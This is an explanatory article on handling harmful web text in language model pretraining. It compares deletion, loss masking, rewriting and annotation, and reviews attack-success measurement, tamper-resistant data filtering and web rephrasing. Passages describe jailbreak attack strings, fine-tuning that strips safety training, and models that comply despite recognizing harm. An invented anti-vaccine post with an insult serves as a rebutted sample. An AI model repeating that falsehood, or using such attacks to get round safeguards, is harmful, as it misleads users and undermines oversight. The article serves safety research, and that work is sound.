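# Rewriting and annotating harmful web text for language model pretraining

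## Harmful text in pretraining corpora and four ways to treat it

Large language models get most of their knowledge and many of their habits of phrasing from web text. Some of that text is abuse, propaganda, or false or dangerous advice. Developers usually filter it, using a classifier to flag harmful documents and deleting them before training. Deletion also removes any true and useful content in those documents, and it leaves a model less able to recognize harmful material when a user presents it, as Wang, Finlayson and colleagues argue in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025). Researchers have therefore tried two alternatives. One is to have a second language model, the rewriter, turn a harmful document into neutral or educational text. The other is to keep the document's wording and attach a warning or a critical commentary.

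### How pretraining works

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model takes in the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that does come next:

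loss at position t = −log p(token t | tokens 1 to t−1)

A model's loss on a token is about 0.69 if it gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave it a probability of 0.01. An optimizer adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the average loss, and repeats this across the whole corpus.

The formula treats all text the same way, whether or not it is true or decent. If a page states a falsehood, training makes each word of it more probable after the words that preceded it, just as it does for a chemistry textbook. But these probabilities depend on everything earlier in the document, and annotation relies on this dependence. A claim that appears among the usual signs of a crank forum need not become equally likely in an encyclopedia entry.

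A developer can also use loss masking, which multiplies the loss at each position by 1 or 0, to choose which tokens the model is trained to produce. A token with a 0 stays in the document, and the model still uses it to predict later tokens, but training no longer pushes the model to produce it. Wang and colleagues apply this to high-risk passages. The model isn't trained to produce a slur, but predicting the harmless sentence that follows still requires some understanding of it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models that train on text containing a special warning tag, with the loss set to zero wherever the tag is the token to predict. The aim is for the model to respond to the tag without learning to write it. After later fine-tuning on risky advice, the masked model was markedly safer than an otherwise identical model trained without the mask, for reasons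 that remain unclear.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Many developers end pretraining with midtraining, when they change the mix of data and lower the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment). Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, mostly with examples of good answers and feedback on the model's own answers. Developers have traditionally done safety training during post-training. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) moved much of it into pretraining, arguing that later training redirects or suppresses harmful tendencies without removing them.

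### What web corpora contain

How much web text counts as harmful depends on where one draws the line between promoting harm and discussing it. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) call a page toxic if it promotes harm, and topical if it treats a harmful subject neutrally, as a news report on a riot or a clinical guide to eating disorders does. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni label a million pages from each of three sources: Common Crawl, a largely unfiltered archive of the web, and C4 and FineWeb, two cleaned collections built from it.

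| Source | Toxic pages | Largest toxic category | Topical pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | Sexual content, 2.2% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | Illegal activity, 0.7% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | Self-inflicted harm, 1.6% | 10.6% |

In both cleaned collections, topical pages outnumber toxic ones by about three to one, so a filter based only on subject matter would delete more pages that discuss harm than pages that are harmful. Conspiracy theories and misinformation, which Mendu and colleagues group under ideological harm, make up only 0.2% to 0.6% of pages.

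These shares include errors from the labeling method. On 491 pages that two experts had labeled by hand, the GPT-4 prompt found 79% of the toxic pages, and 87% of the pages it flagged were toxic. For hate and violence, the figures fell to 61% and 73%, and the errors typically involved pages that only report a hateful statement or a violent incident. The 87% may not hold for a random crawl, because at most about a third of the test pages were toxic, while a random crawl has a much larger share of harmless pages that could be wrongly flagged.

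Running a large model over trillions of tokens is expensive, so developers often have it label a sample and then train a much smaller classifier on the labels. Mendu and colleagues built a classifier with 149 million parameters this way. Maini and colleagues did something similar, but used a rubric that runs from 0 to 5 instead of a two-way or three-way split. Each page receives the highest score for which it qualifies.

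| Score | Name | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | Nothing unsuitable for any audience, children included |
| 1 | Minimally unsafe | Mild profanity, passing references to alcohol, mild romance |
| 2 | Slightly unsafe | Minor personal insults; mild medical, legal or financial advice without a disclaimer; brief mentions of controversial topics |
| 3 | Moderately unsafe | Stereotypes and insults to social groups without aggressive intent; non-graphic sexual content; moderate violence; brief mentions of weapons, crime or self-harm |
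| 4 | Clearly unsafe | Slurs and strong profanity; detailed advice that could lead to harm; extremist beliefs and conspiracy theories; encouragement of violence or self-harm |
| 5 | Highly unsafe | Hate speech and threats; instructions for illegal or harmful acts; graphic adult content involving illegal activity; private data disclosed without consent |

The scale grades how suitable a page is for a general audience, not how dangerous it is to train on. A sober local history that briefly mentions crime can score 3, the same as a page of ethnic stereotypes.

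Maini and colleagues scored each page in the corpus with both the language model Qwen 2.5-7B and a small fine-tuned text classifier, then kept the higher score to miss as little harmful text as possible. The pair caught 95% of the pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or higher and 75% of those it had scored 3 or higher. At the lower threshold, Llama Guard, a ready-made safety classifier, caught 10% and a profanity checker caught 3%.

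This caution causes false alarms on harmless pages. The adopted pair scores too many pages above 0 when their true score is 0, and smaller models that the team tried scored some harmless pages at 3 or 4. LLaMA 3.1-8B gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure, apparently because of a joke about the sun. A 3-billion-parameter model from the same family gave a 3 to a regional climate forecast. Qwen 2.5-1.5B gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten, citing illegal activity. If the developer filters out flagged pages, an error like this removes one harmless page from the corpus. If the developer rewrites them instead, the harmless page goes to a rewriter with instructions to handle a very sensitive topic carefully.

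### One post under four treatments

Take an invented forum post:

> They pulled the swine flu shot in December 1976 because people were coming down with Guillain-Barré. Big surprise. They designed that vaccine to kill us, and the nurses who handed it out were brainless cattle.

The opening sentence is true. In 1976 the United States began a program to vaccinate its population after a new influenza strain spread among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979) states that the program stopped on December 16, 1976 because of a rise in reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. It estimates the added risk for adults at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations.

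The claim about the vaccine's purpose is false. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, describe an attempt to protect people before a possible pandemic. The program vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. Sencer and Millar were insiders defending their own record, but the advisory sessions and congressional hearings behind the program were public. By December officials had seen no spread of the new strain, so even a small risk from the vaccine was enough to make them stop the program.

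The post scores 4 on the scale above because it spreads a conspiracy theory; the insult alone might have scored 3. The post is a difficult case because its true sentence makes the false one seem more credible.

A developer who keeps the post adds it to the corpus unchanged. The model trains to predict every token with the same loss, whether the token is part of the date or the insult. A variant keeps the text but masks the loss on the last sentence. The model then isn't trained to write the false claim and the insult, but they remain as context for any later replies in the thread.

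Deleting the post removes the falsehood and the insult from the training data, but it also removes the correct account of why the program ended. Other pages may supply that account, and they probably do if the episode is well known.

Rewriting replaces the post, and the model trains only on the tokens of the new version. What these contain depends on the rewriter's instructions. Detoxification removes abusive wording and keeps the meaning, so a faithful detoxified version might read:

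Harmful web text can mix accurate statements with false ones. For example, a passage might correctly say that officials halted swine flu vaccinations in December 1976 after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome among vaccinated people, then claim that the vaccine's makers intended it to kill people and that the nurses who administered it did not think for themselves. There is no evidence that the makers intended to kill anyone, and the claim about the nurses is an unsupported generalization.

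The tone has improved and the falsehood has survived intact. If anything it looks more respectable. Educational rewriting, which has the rewriter teach about the subject and explain the harm, would give something closer to this:

> In 1976, US health officials feared a swine flu pandemic and began a national vaccination program. They halted it that December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome among vaccinated people. Some people falsely claim that the vaccine's makers intended it to kill. Insults against the nurses who gave the injections are unfair.

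The original post doesn't contain the correction, so the rewriter has to supply it from its own knowledge. If that knowledge is wrong, the model trains on the error.

Maini and colleagues rephrased only pages with scores of 1 to 3, so they would not have rephrased this post. They turned pages with scores of 4 and 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into moral lessons. Another developer could set the boundary elsewhere, and this section uses the post to compare the treatments themselves.

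Annotation leaves the original words in place and adds to them:

> Warning: the post below contains a false claim about a vaccine and an insult.
>
> They pulled the swine flu shot in December 1976 because people were coming down with Guillain-Barré. Big surprise. They designed that vaccine to kill us, and the nurses who handed it out were brainless cattle.
>
> Comment: Officials did halt the program after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, but they had started it to prevent a pandemic. The claim that anyone meant the vaccine to kill is false.

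Unless the developer masks part of it, the model trains on all of this, including the false claim and the insult. A warning before the post is part of the context the model uses to predict it. A comment after the post cannot affect those predictions, because the model predicts text from left to right, but it does train the model to follow such posts with a correction. An annotation can also be a single short tag. Maini and colleagues inserted copies of their tag at random positions throughout an unsafe passage, amounting to 5% of its length.

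### Attack success rate

Most comparisons of these treatments rely on a single metric, the attack success rate. Researchers give a model a set of harmful requests, and a judge decides whether each response complies. The rate is the share that do, and a lower rate is supposed to mean a safer model. Base models do not take requests, so Maini and colleagues reworded the requests as openings for the model to complete.

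The attack success rate depends heavily on the training stage, so it means little unless one knows at which stage the researchers measured it. Their comparison model, trained on unaltered web text, produced harmful completions for 44% of the prompts as a base model. They describe its rate after post-training with safety examples as near zero. Further fine-tuning on harmless grade-school arithmetic brought the rate to 38.8%. They say this last step nearly quadrupled the rate, which implies a starting point of about 10%, so "near zero" looks like an understatement.

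The choice of test prompts also affects how harmful a model appears. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts that included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. A model that answers such questions helpfully gets a worse score. Repeated attempts also raise the measured rate. If a model complies with a request 1% of the time, a tester who tries 392 times and counts any success has a 98% chance of succeeding.

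Then there is the judge, usually another language model or a trained classifier. Let α be the true share of harmful responses, TPR the share of these that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless responses that it wrongly counts. The expected result is

expected attack success rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

If a judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05, a model whose true rate is 5% would score about 9%, and more than half of its apparent failures would be false alarms. Scores can be distorted even when the judge is equally accurate on every model. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The systems score 60% and 46% because the judge overcounts on one and undercounts on the other.

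Measurements suggest that this happens in practice. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight judges to the same 1,040 responses from two Llama chat models under attack. Llama-3's measured attack success rate ranged from 1.9% with the HarmBench classifier to 7.7% with OpenAI's moderation tool, compared with 5.0% by human labels. Llama-2 appeared more vulnerable than Llama-3 under the HarmBench classifier and safer under the moderation tool, while the human labels showed little difference. The moderation tool had mostly flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The human labels came from a single annotator, so they are only a reference point. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that, on 6,442 human-verified samples, language-model judges performed on average only slightly better than chance under adversarial conditions.

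Maini and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier as their judge, with slightly altered instructions. In the test by Wan and colleagues, the classifier missed 21 of the 48 responses that the annotator had counted as harmful. Sixteen of the missed responses came from Llama-3, and 14 of those answered requests for misinformation, such as fake news. A test that relies on this classifier could therefore overstate the safety of a model that would readily write the swine flu post's false claim on request.

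## Knowing about harmful material and being disposed to produce it

A model could learn at least four things from a document like the swine flu post. It can learn facts, such as when the program stopped and why. It can learn to recognize such material, so that it can tell a conspiracy post from an ordinary complaint about side effects. It can learn to produce a similar post when someone asks for one. And it can develop a tendency to write this way unasked, for example by insulting nurses when a user asks where to get a flu shot.

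A model's factual knowledge of harmful material, its ability to recognize it, and its propensity to produce it need separate tests. Researchers measure knowledge with quiz questions, recognition by having the model label texts, and propensity by giving the model ordinary openings and scoring what it writes. The attack success rate is harder to interpret, because a low rate can mean either that the model cannot write harmful text or that it has learned to refuse.

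A model can have some of these four without the others. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a paper on models that write code, reviews evidence that a model can represent a request internally as harmful and still comply with it, so recognizing harm doesn't guarantee refusal. A model can also keep the ability to produce harmful material after training has made it less inclined to do so. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites experiments in which fine-tuning on ten adversarial examples broke an assistant's safety training. One explanation it gives is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer and leaves the rest of the model's behavior much as it was.

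### The argument for rewriting

The case for rewriting or annotating harmful documents has three premises:

1. Deletion removes facts and recognition that a safe model needs.
2. A model can have those facts and that recognition without the propensity to produce harmful text.
3. A rewritten or annotated document teaches the facts and the recognition without teaching the propensity.

If all three are true, deletion loses something that the other treatments would keep. But the argument doesn't cover the ability to produce harmful text on request. This gap hardly matters for insults, since any model that knows the words and follows instructions can write them, but it does matter for weapons instructions, where that ability is the main thing a developer wants to prevent.

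Rewriting and annotation have opposite weaknesses. A polite paraphrase of a racist rant keeps any facts in it but little of the wording that would help a model recognize other rants. Annotation keeps that wording, but it also trains the model to predict it unless the developer masks the loss on those words. Developers would need to test whether a warning reduces the model's resulting tendency to produce such text.

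Text that only describes bad behavior can still change how a model behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models trained on synthetic text about misaligned AI systems became less aligned. Because a language model is itself an AI system, the effect may not extend to text about other subjects, such as human bigots. Still, a developer can't assume that a document is safe to train on just because it doesn't recommend the bad behavior it describes.

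### Does a model need to see toxic text?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether training a model on abusive text makes it easier to reduce the model's abusive output afterwards. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of text from C4 plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive talk. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained each version twice with different random seeds.

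Their reasoning starts from how models store concepts. A network seems to represent many concepts as directions in the space of its internal activations. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other concept:

entanglement of concept i = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are vectors of length one along the two directions. A value of 0 means one could suppress the concept without disturbing any other. A value of 1 means the concept shares its direction with another, so suppressing one suppresses or distorts both.

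In a toy network that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than common ones. As the researchers added examples of the rare features, their entanglement fell toward that of the common features, about 0.8. If toxicity works the same way, a model that has seen little abuse will represent toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, and a developer who later suppresses it will also damage those concepts.

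Li and colleagues looked for this in the larger models using probes, which are simple linear classifiers that predict from one component's activations whether the input text is toxic. They trained a probe for every attention head and compared the model trained without 4chan data to the one trained with 25%. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the second model (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The gain was small, but the second model also had more heads with very accurate probes, and those heads are the useful ones for the next step. The models also got better at labeling toxic statements when asked directly.

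Li and colleagues then steered the model as it generated text, shifting the activations of 30 selected heads away from toxicity along the direction that the probes found. They tried three steering strengths, and also tested a prompt asking for respectful output and two standard kinds of post-training. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 (lower is better) for continuations of ToxiGen prompts, which concern minority groups.

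| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan data | 10% 4chan data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained without it. With each treatment it was less toxic, though only slightly after fine-tuning on example answers. Steered models were least toxic when 4chan made up 10% of the training data. Their toxicity rose again at higher shares but stayed below that of the steered model trained without 4chan. With preference training, the ToxiGen score was lowest at 15% and higher at 20%. Li and colleagues warn that the best share will differ for other models.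 Ten percent is more than twice the share of toxic text that Mendu and colleagues found in raw Common Crawl.

Strong steering gave the 4chan-trained model its toxicity score of 2.6, but it also raised that model's loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23. The clean model's loss rose less, from 2.60 to 2.88. Weak steering is better evidence for the method. It brought the 4chan-trained model's toxicity score to 16.3 with a loss of 2.65, so that model was both less toxic and more fluent than the clean model under strong steering.

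General ability barely changed. On MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored 31.2% with no 4chan data, 32.8% when 4chan made up 20% of the data, and 31.4% when it made up 25%.

Neither model lost the ability to produce harmful text. Li and colleagues attacked both with strings of characters optimized to force compliance. Without steering, the attack worked on about 80% of prompts for each model. With strong steering, it worked on 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the other. That difference is 15 prompts out of 200 and could be due to chance.

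These results support the premise that a model needs exposure to toxic text to recognize it, at least in a small model. They are weaker support for rewriting, because Li and colleagues used the original 4chan posts rather than polite paraphrases, and the benefit may depend on wording that a rewriter would remove. The experiment doesn't test complete deletion either, since about 2% of C4 pages are toxic by Mendu and colleagues' count. Without further treatment, the base model trained on 4chan posts is also more toxic than the one trained without them.

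### Whose text the filters remove

Deletion can also remove harmless text. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four filters that developers use on pretraining data: a list of slurs, a list of sexual vocabulary and two trained classifiers. They ran the filters on Common Crawl sentences that mention people's gender or region of origin.

The list of sexual vocabulary that developers used to build C4 flagged 76.8% of sentences that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention people who are not transgender. It flagged 61.4% of sentences that mention women and 47.3% of those that mention men. According to the paper, the comparison covers only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so these rates would overstate how often the list flags ordinary text.

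Stranisci and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that all the filters flag marginalized groups too often. The slur list flagged 3.5% of mentions of transgender people and 5.7% of other mentions. One classifier also flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often, and the other flagged almost nothing. Most of the disparity comes from the slur list, which matches words regardless of context.

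Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and judged whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so this figure is not the filters' error rate on web text in general. There were also only two readers, and their agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

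They most often wanted to keep a sentence for its practical information (76 cases). In one case, a classifier had flagged a description of how an examiner scrapes a wart to see the blood clots inside. They defended 54 sentences as political viewpoints, 37 as representing a group, and 16 as first-person testimony.

Deletion discards useful text, though a better filter could prevent some of this loss without a rewriter. Rewriting depends on the same filters, so if they wrongly flagged a transgender woman's account of her own life, the model would train on a rewriter's version instead of her own words.

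### Where the knowledge itself is the danger

The main objection to rewriting applies to subjects where a developer doesn't want the model to learn the facts themselves. If a document explains how to do something catastrophic, a rewrite that keeps its true content keeps the hazard, and a more faithful rewrite keeps more of it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) show in *Deep Ignorance* how much deletion can achieve in such a case. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on unfiltered text and some on filtered text. They measured the models' knowledge related to biological threats with a public set of exam questions that experts had designed as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

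Their stricter filter deleted any document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage and 9.4% in midtraining. The looser version used the same list in the main stage, but in midtraining it deleted only the matching documents that a classifier also labeled relevant, about 5% of the total. The researchers replaced deleted documents so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

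On multiple-choice questions that other models couldn't guess from the answer options alone, the unfiltered model got 43% right. The filtered models got 34% to 35%, compared with 25% for random guessing. When the researchers hid the options and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each possible answer, the filtered models performed at about chance. Filtering barely affected knowledge of other subjects. With the looser filter, the MMLU score fell from 45.7% to 44.7%, and scores on three tests of common sense and reading rose slightly.

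The more striking result is that the filtered models resisted tampering. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, and a few hundred steps or fewer usually undo the protections that developers add in post-training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as the best post-training protections did. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly disabled a post-training method that scrambles the model's processing of dangerous topics.

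Stephen Casper overstated the study's results when he said in a University of Oxford announcement that the resulting model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". The filtered models still beat chance on the multiple-choice questions, and they could use dangerous information when a passage in the prompt supplied it. None of the defenses the team tried, alone or combined, withstood fine-tuning together with such a passage.

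O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much fine-tuning for a capable attacker. They expect the shortage of good training text to be the bigger obstacle, since building the test questions and their accompanying documents cost more than $200,000. If they are right, that is a reason against rewriting, because a developer who turns hazardous papers into clear educational prose does some of the attacker's collecting and editing, and trains the model on the result.

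They also had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous documents unfaithfully, replacing true content with plausible errors, and mixed the results into the midtraining data. This brought no convincing improvement over deletion alone and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even false text on the subject made the models familiar enough with its vocabulary to guess better. So introducing errors is not an easy way for a rewriter to keep a subject in the training data while removing the hazard.

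The filters in this study were crude. The documents they deleted included a news item on oil prices that mentioned a new Covid variant, a page on a canceled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying. General scores barely changed despite such losses, which weakens the claim that deletion deprives a model of facts it needs. When a subject is well covered, other pages can largely replace the deleted ones. The scores don't measure whether the model lost obscure facts that appeared on only a few of the deleted pages.

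A model can evidently learn to refuse a class of hazardous requests without knowing how to carry them out. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered training data by removing individual tokens related to a target subject instead of whole documents. This worked better as models grew, and it did not harm alignment. Their experiments also suggest that filtering and refusal training can protect better together than either does alone.

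This looks inconsistent with Li and colleagues' findings, and with Maini and colleagues' report that training on the safest documents alone raised attack success. To reconcile these results, O'Brien and colleagues propose that deletion works for precise technical knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small number of documents. They suggest that a model can learn toxicity and compliance without such knowledge, from general skills and a few examples, so deletion removes little of the ability to produce them and may remove its ability to recognize them.

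To check this, O'Brien and colleagues tested two assistants from Maini and colleagues, one trained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. The filtered assistant was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and it was much easier to mislead with a prompt that contained examples of harmful compliance. These models have 1.7 billion parameters, about a quarter the size of those in the main experiment. O'Brien and colleagues present their explanation as speculation, though it fits the results on both sides. They count attempted compliance as a propensity because a model can comply with a request and still give a useless answer. Their use of "propensity" is therefore broader than one that covers only harmful output nobody asked for.

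### Three hard cases

When a page gives accurate instructions for something very dangerous, knowing the facts is nearly the same as being able to produce the instructions, because a model that has memorized the steps can repeat them. A faithful educational rewrite might add a paragraph on ethics and present the steps more clearly than the original. Adding a comment leaves the steps unchanged. A rewriter could instead reduce the page to a general statement that the activity exists and why it is dangerous, which would help the model recognize the activity. But the developer would then depend on the rewriter to leave out the right details in every such document, including details whose importance only a specialist would see. Deleting the page is safer, and the model can still be given the knowledge later. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could give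 trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge, which the model would read at the time of use.

A persuasive extremist essay, by contrast, may contain few facts that the model couldn't find elsewhere, and deleting it would not make the model unable to write propaganda, which takes only general skill at argument. But the essay can help the model learn to recognize propaganda by its euphemisms, its selective history, and the way it turns a grievance into a case against a group of people. A rewrite that removes the abuse and keeps the argument could make the essay more persuasive. A rewrite that summarizes and rebuts the essay will teach the claims and the replies, but little of the rhetoric that helps identify similar essays. Adding critical commentary to the intact text keeps the rhetoric but risks teaching the model to write it. Masking the loss on the essay itself, as Wang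 and colleagues do with high-risk passages, would in principle reduce that risk. The case for annotating such an essay is therefore stronger than the case for rewriting it.

A survivor of a racist attack might quote what the attackers shouted. Mendu and colleagues would presumably call this page topical, since it doesn't promote harm. On Maini and colleagues' scale, though, the slurs could bring it to 4, the same score as pages that use them in earnest, and a word list would flag it. Deletion would remove a firsthand account of what it is like to be abused. Detoxification would replace the quoted words with a phrase such as "they insulted me", and an educational rewrite would probably turn the account into a third-person lesson about racism. Both rewrites would lose evidence of what happened, and the model would lose an example of slurs in a context that shows their harm. The page already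 contains the context that an annotator would want to add, so the developer should leave it unchanged. That requires a classifier that can distinguish quoting a slur from using one, which GPT-4 sometimes failed to do in Mendu and colleagues' test.

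## Rephrasing web documents with language models

Researchers developed rephrasing to make pretraining more efficient, and only later applied it to harmful text. Much of the web is noisy and badly written, so developers use quality filters as well as safety filters, and the quality filters delete far more. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the filtering for DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, two widely used English collections, removes around 90% of the text. A developer can train on the remainder more than once, but the benefit shrinks after about four passes. To get more out of the same pages, a rewriter produces a cleaner or differently organized version of each one, and the developer usually trains on a mix of rephrased and original text.

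### The first recipe

*Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto et al., 2024) introduced the method that later work builds on. Its first author, Pratyush Maini, was also first author of *Safety Pretraining* a year later.

"Rephrasing the Web" used Mistral-7B, an open, instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, to rephrase documents from C4. The model received at most 300 tokens at a time, because it often lost information when given more. Prompts asked for four styles: text a toddler could understand, English like Wikipedia's, terse and difficult prose, and a question-and-answer conversation. The pretraining data mixed rephrased and original text in equal parts, so that the model being pretrained would still learn to cope with typos and other noise in the originals.

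In the main experiment they trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, using the question-and-answer style for the rephrased half.

| Source text | Average on 8 tests of general understanding | Average on 5 tests of specialized knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Half of C4 (85 billion tokens) | 47.4% | 43.1% |
| All of C4 (170 billion tokens) | 47.3% | 43.5% |
| Half of C4 plus rephrased versions | 49.4% | 45.5% |

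Doubling the amount of original text barely changed the scores, while adding rephrased versions raised each average by two points or slightly more. Maini, Seto and colleagues estimate that their method makes pretraining about three times faster. On MMLU, though, every model scored close to the 25% that guessing would give, so the experiment can't show whether rephrasing helps with harder academic questions.

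The paper also reports perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss, on 21 kinds of text from the Pile. Lower perplexity is better. The abstract gives an average improvement of more than 10%, but the body gives 50%, with no explanation for the difference, so the test scores are the better guide.

### Growth to trillions of tokens

Su and colleagues at Nvidia used Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, to produce 1.9 trillion tokens of rephrased text, which they combined with 4.4 trillion tokens of original web text. They sorted Common Crawl pages by quality and rephrased the best and the worst. For the worst pages, they used the Wikipedia-style prompt from *Rephrasing the Web* to remove errors and clutter. For the best pages, they wanted more text that wasn't an exact repeat, so they added prompts for question-and-answer pairs, a condensed passage, an extract of the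 page's knowledge and a list of its key facts. They split pages into passages of at most 512 to 2,000 tokens, depending on the prompt, because the model oversimplified longer ones.

Su and colleagues tested rephrasing on both low-quality and high-quality pages, using models with 8 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens. Replacing the low-quality pages with rephrased versions raised the average on ten tests from 52.5% to 54.0%, though the MMLU score fell by about a point. The researchers say that such drops may come from false statements that the rewriter introduced, but they did not check whether its output was faithful to the originals. For the high-quality pages, a model trained on eight repetitions of the originals averaged 55.8%, while one trained on four repetitions plus rephrased versions averaged 56.7%.

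*Recycling the Web* (2025) describes ReWire, a method that gives the rewriter more freedom. Llama-3.3-70B first reasons about a page's purpose and the steps that would achieve it, then writes an improved version. A classifier filters the results. The corpus contains about 400 billion tokens. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained small models on several corpora and found no gain from ReWire over DCLM. ReWire scored 13.49 and DCLM scored 13.77, averaged over 12 tests. Matching DCLM is still useful, because ReWire's source pool includes pages that DCLM's quality filter would delete. They also applied ReWire's prompt to well-rated FineWeb pages, using a rewriter with 4 billion parameters, and mixed the output equally with originals. That mixture scored 14.58, compared with 11.82 for the originals alone.

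*BeyondWeb* (2025), from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, reports the largest gains. The training mix was 40% rephrased text and 60% RedPajama, a lightly curated web collection. Compared with RedPajama alone, this mix raised the average score on 14 tests by 6.7, 7.3 and 7.1 points for models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, respectively. DatologyAI's text also beat Nemotron-CC's rephrased text by 2.0 to 3.1 points. But DatologyAI rephrased pages that it had first selected for quality with its own methods, so some of the gain over RedPajama may come from the selection.

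By 2025, large developers commonly rephrased web documents for pretraining. *BeyondWeb* lists Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose makers report substantial use of rephrasing or meaningful gains from it. DatologyAI's *Eating the Rainbow* describes a corpus for Arcee AI's Trinity models that combines more than 10 trillion synthetic tokens with 10 trillion tokens of curated web text.

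Two corpora from 2026 used much smaller rewriters than ReWire's. Niklaus and colleagues, most of them at Hugging Face, built FinePhrase, an open corpus of 486 billion tokens, by having the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 rewrite FineWeb pages as tables, FAQs, tutorials and math word problems. The table version scored highest, at 17.18 on the same 12 tests, 3.41 points above DCLM. In *From Data to Device* (2026), Qwen3-8B rewrote 84 billion tokens of German text that had rated poorly for educational value, producing 73 billion tokens in the style of textbooks or blogs. A model trained only on the rewritten text did about as well as models trained on original text with higher ratings.

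### Why it helps

One possible reason rephrasing helps is that it makes text denser. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Wikipedia-style versions of DCLM pages averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the originals, though a cap of 1,024 tokens on the output accounts for some of the difference. To test the effect of density, the *BeyondWeb* team had a model with 8 billion parameters summarize web pages. Training on a mix of summaries and originals raised the average score from 45.5% to about 47%, roughly the same as the team got from Cosmopedia, a corpus of textbook-style articles that a larger model wrote from topic prompts. BeyondWeb's full method reached 50.4% in the same setting, so condensing explains only part of its advantage.

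Rephrasing may also help because it puts knowledge in the format in which people later ask for it. Chat is the main use of language models, but DatologyAI estimates that only about 3% of web text is conversational. The company tested this explanation without rephrasing, by raising the share of natural conversational text in the training data to 50%. The average score rose by 0.9 points, and most of that gain came by the time the share reached 20%.

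Niklaus and colleagues found a larger effect when the rewriter changed the format. With the same source pages and rewriter, Wikipedia-style paraphrases scored 13.14, question lists 14.45, tables 14.83 and word problems 15.31. Some of this difference probably arises because the new formats resemble the tests. Tables improved the score on SQuAD v2, a test of answering questions about a passage, by 18.7 points. Because SQuAD v2 is one of twelve tests, that gain adds about 1.6 points to the average, close to half of the best overall improvement they report. But the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, fell from 9.25 to 7.66.

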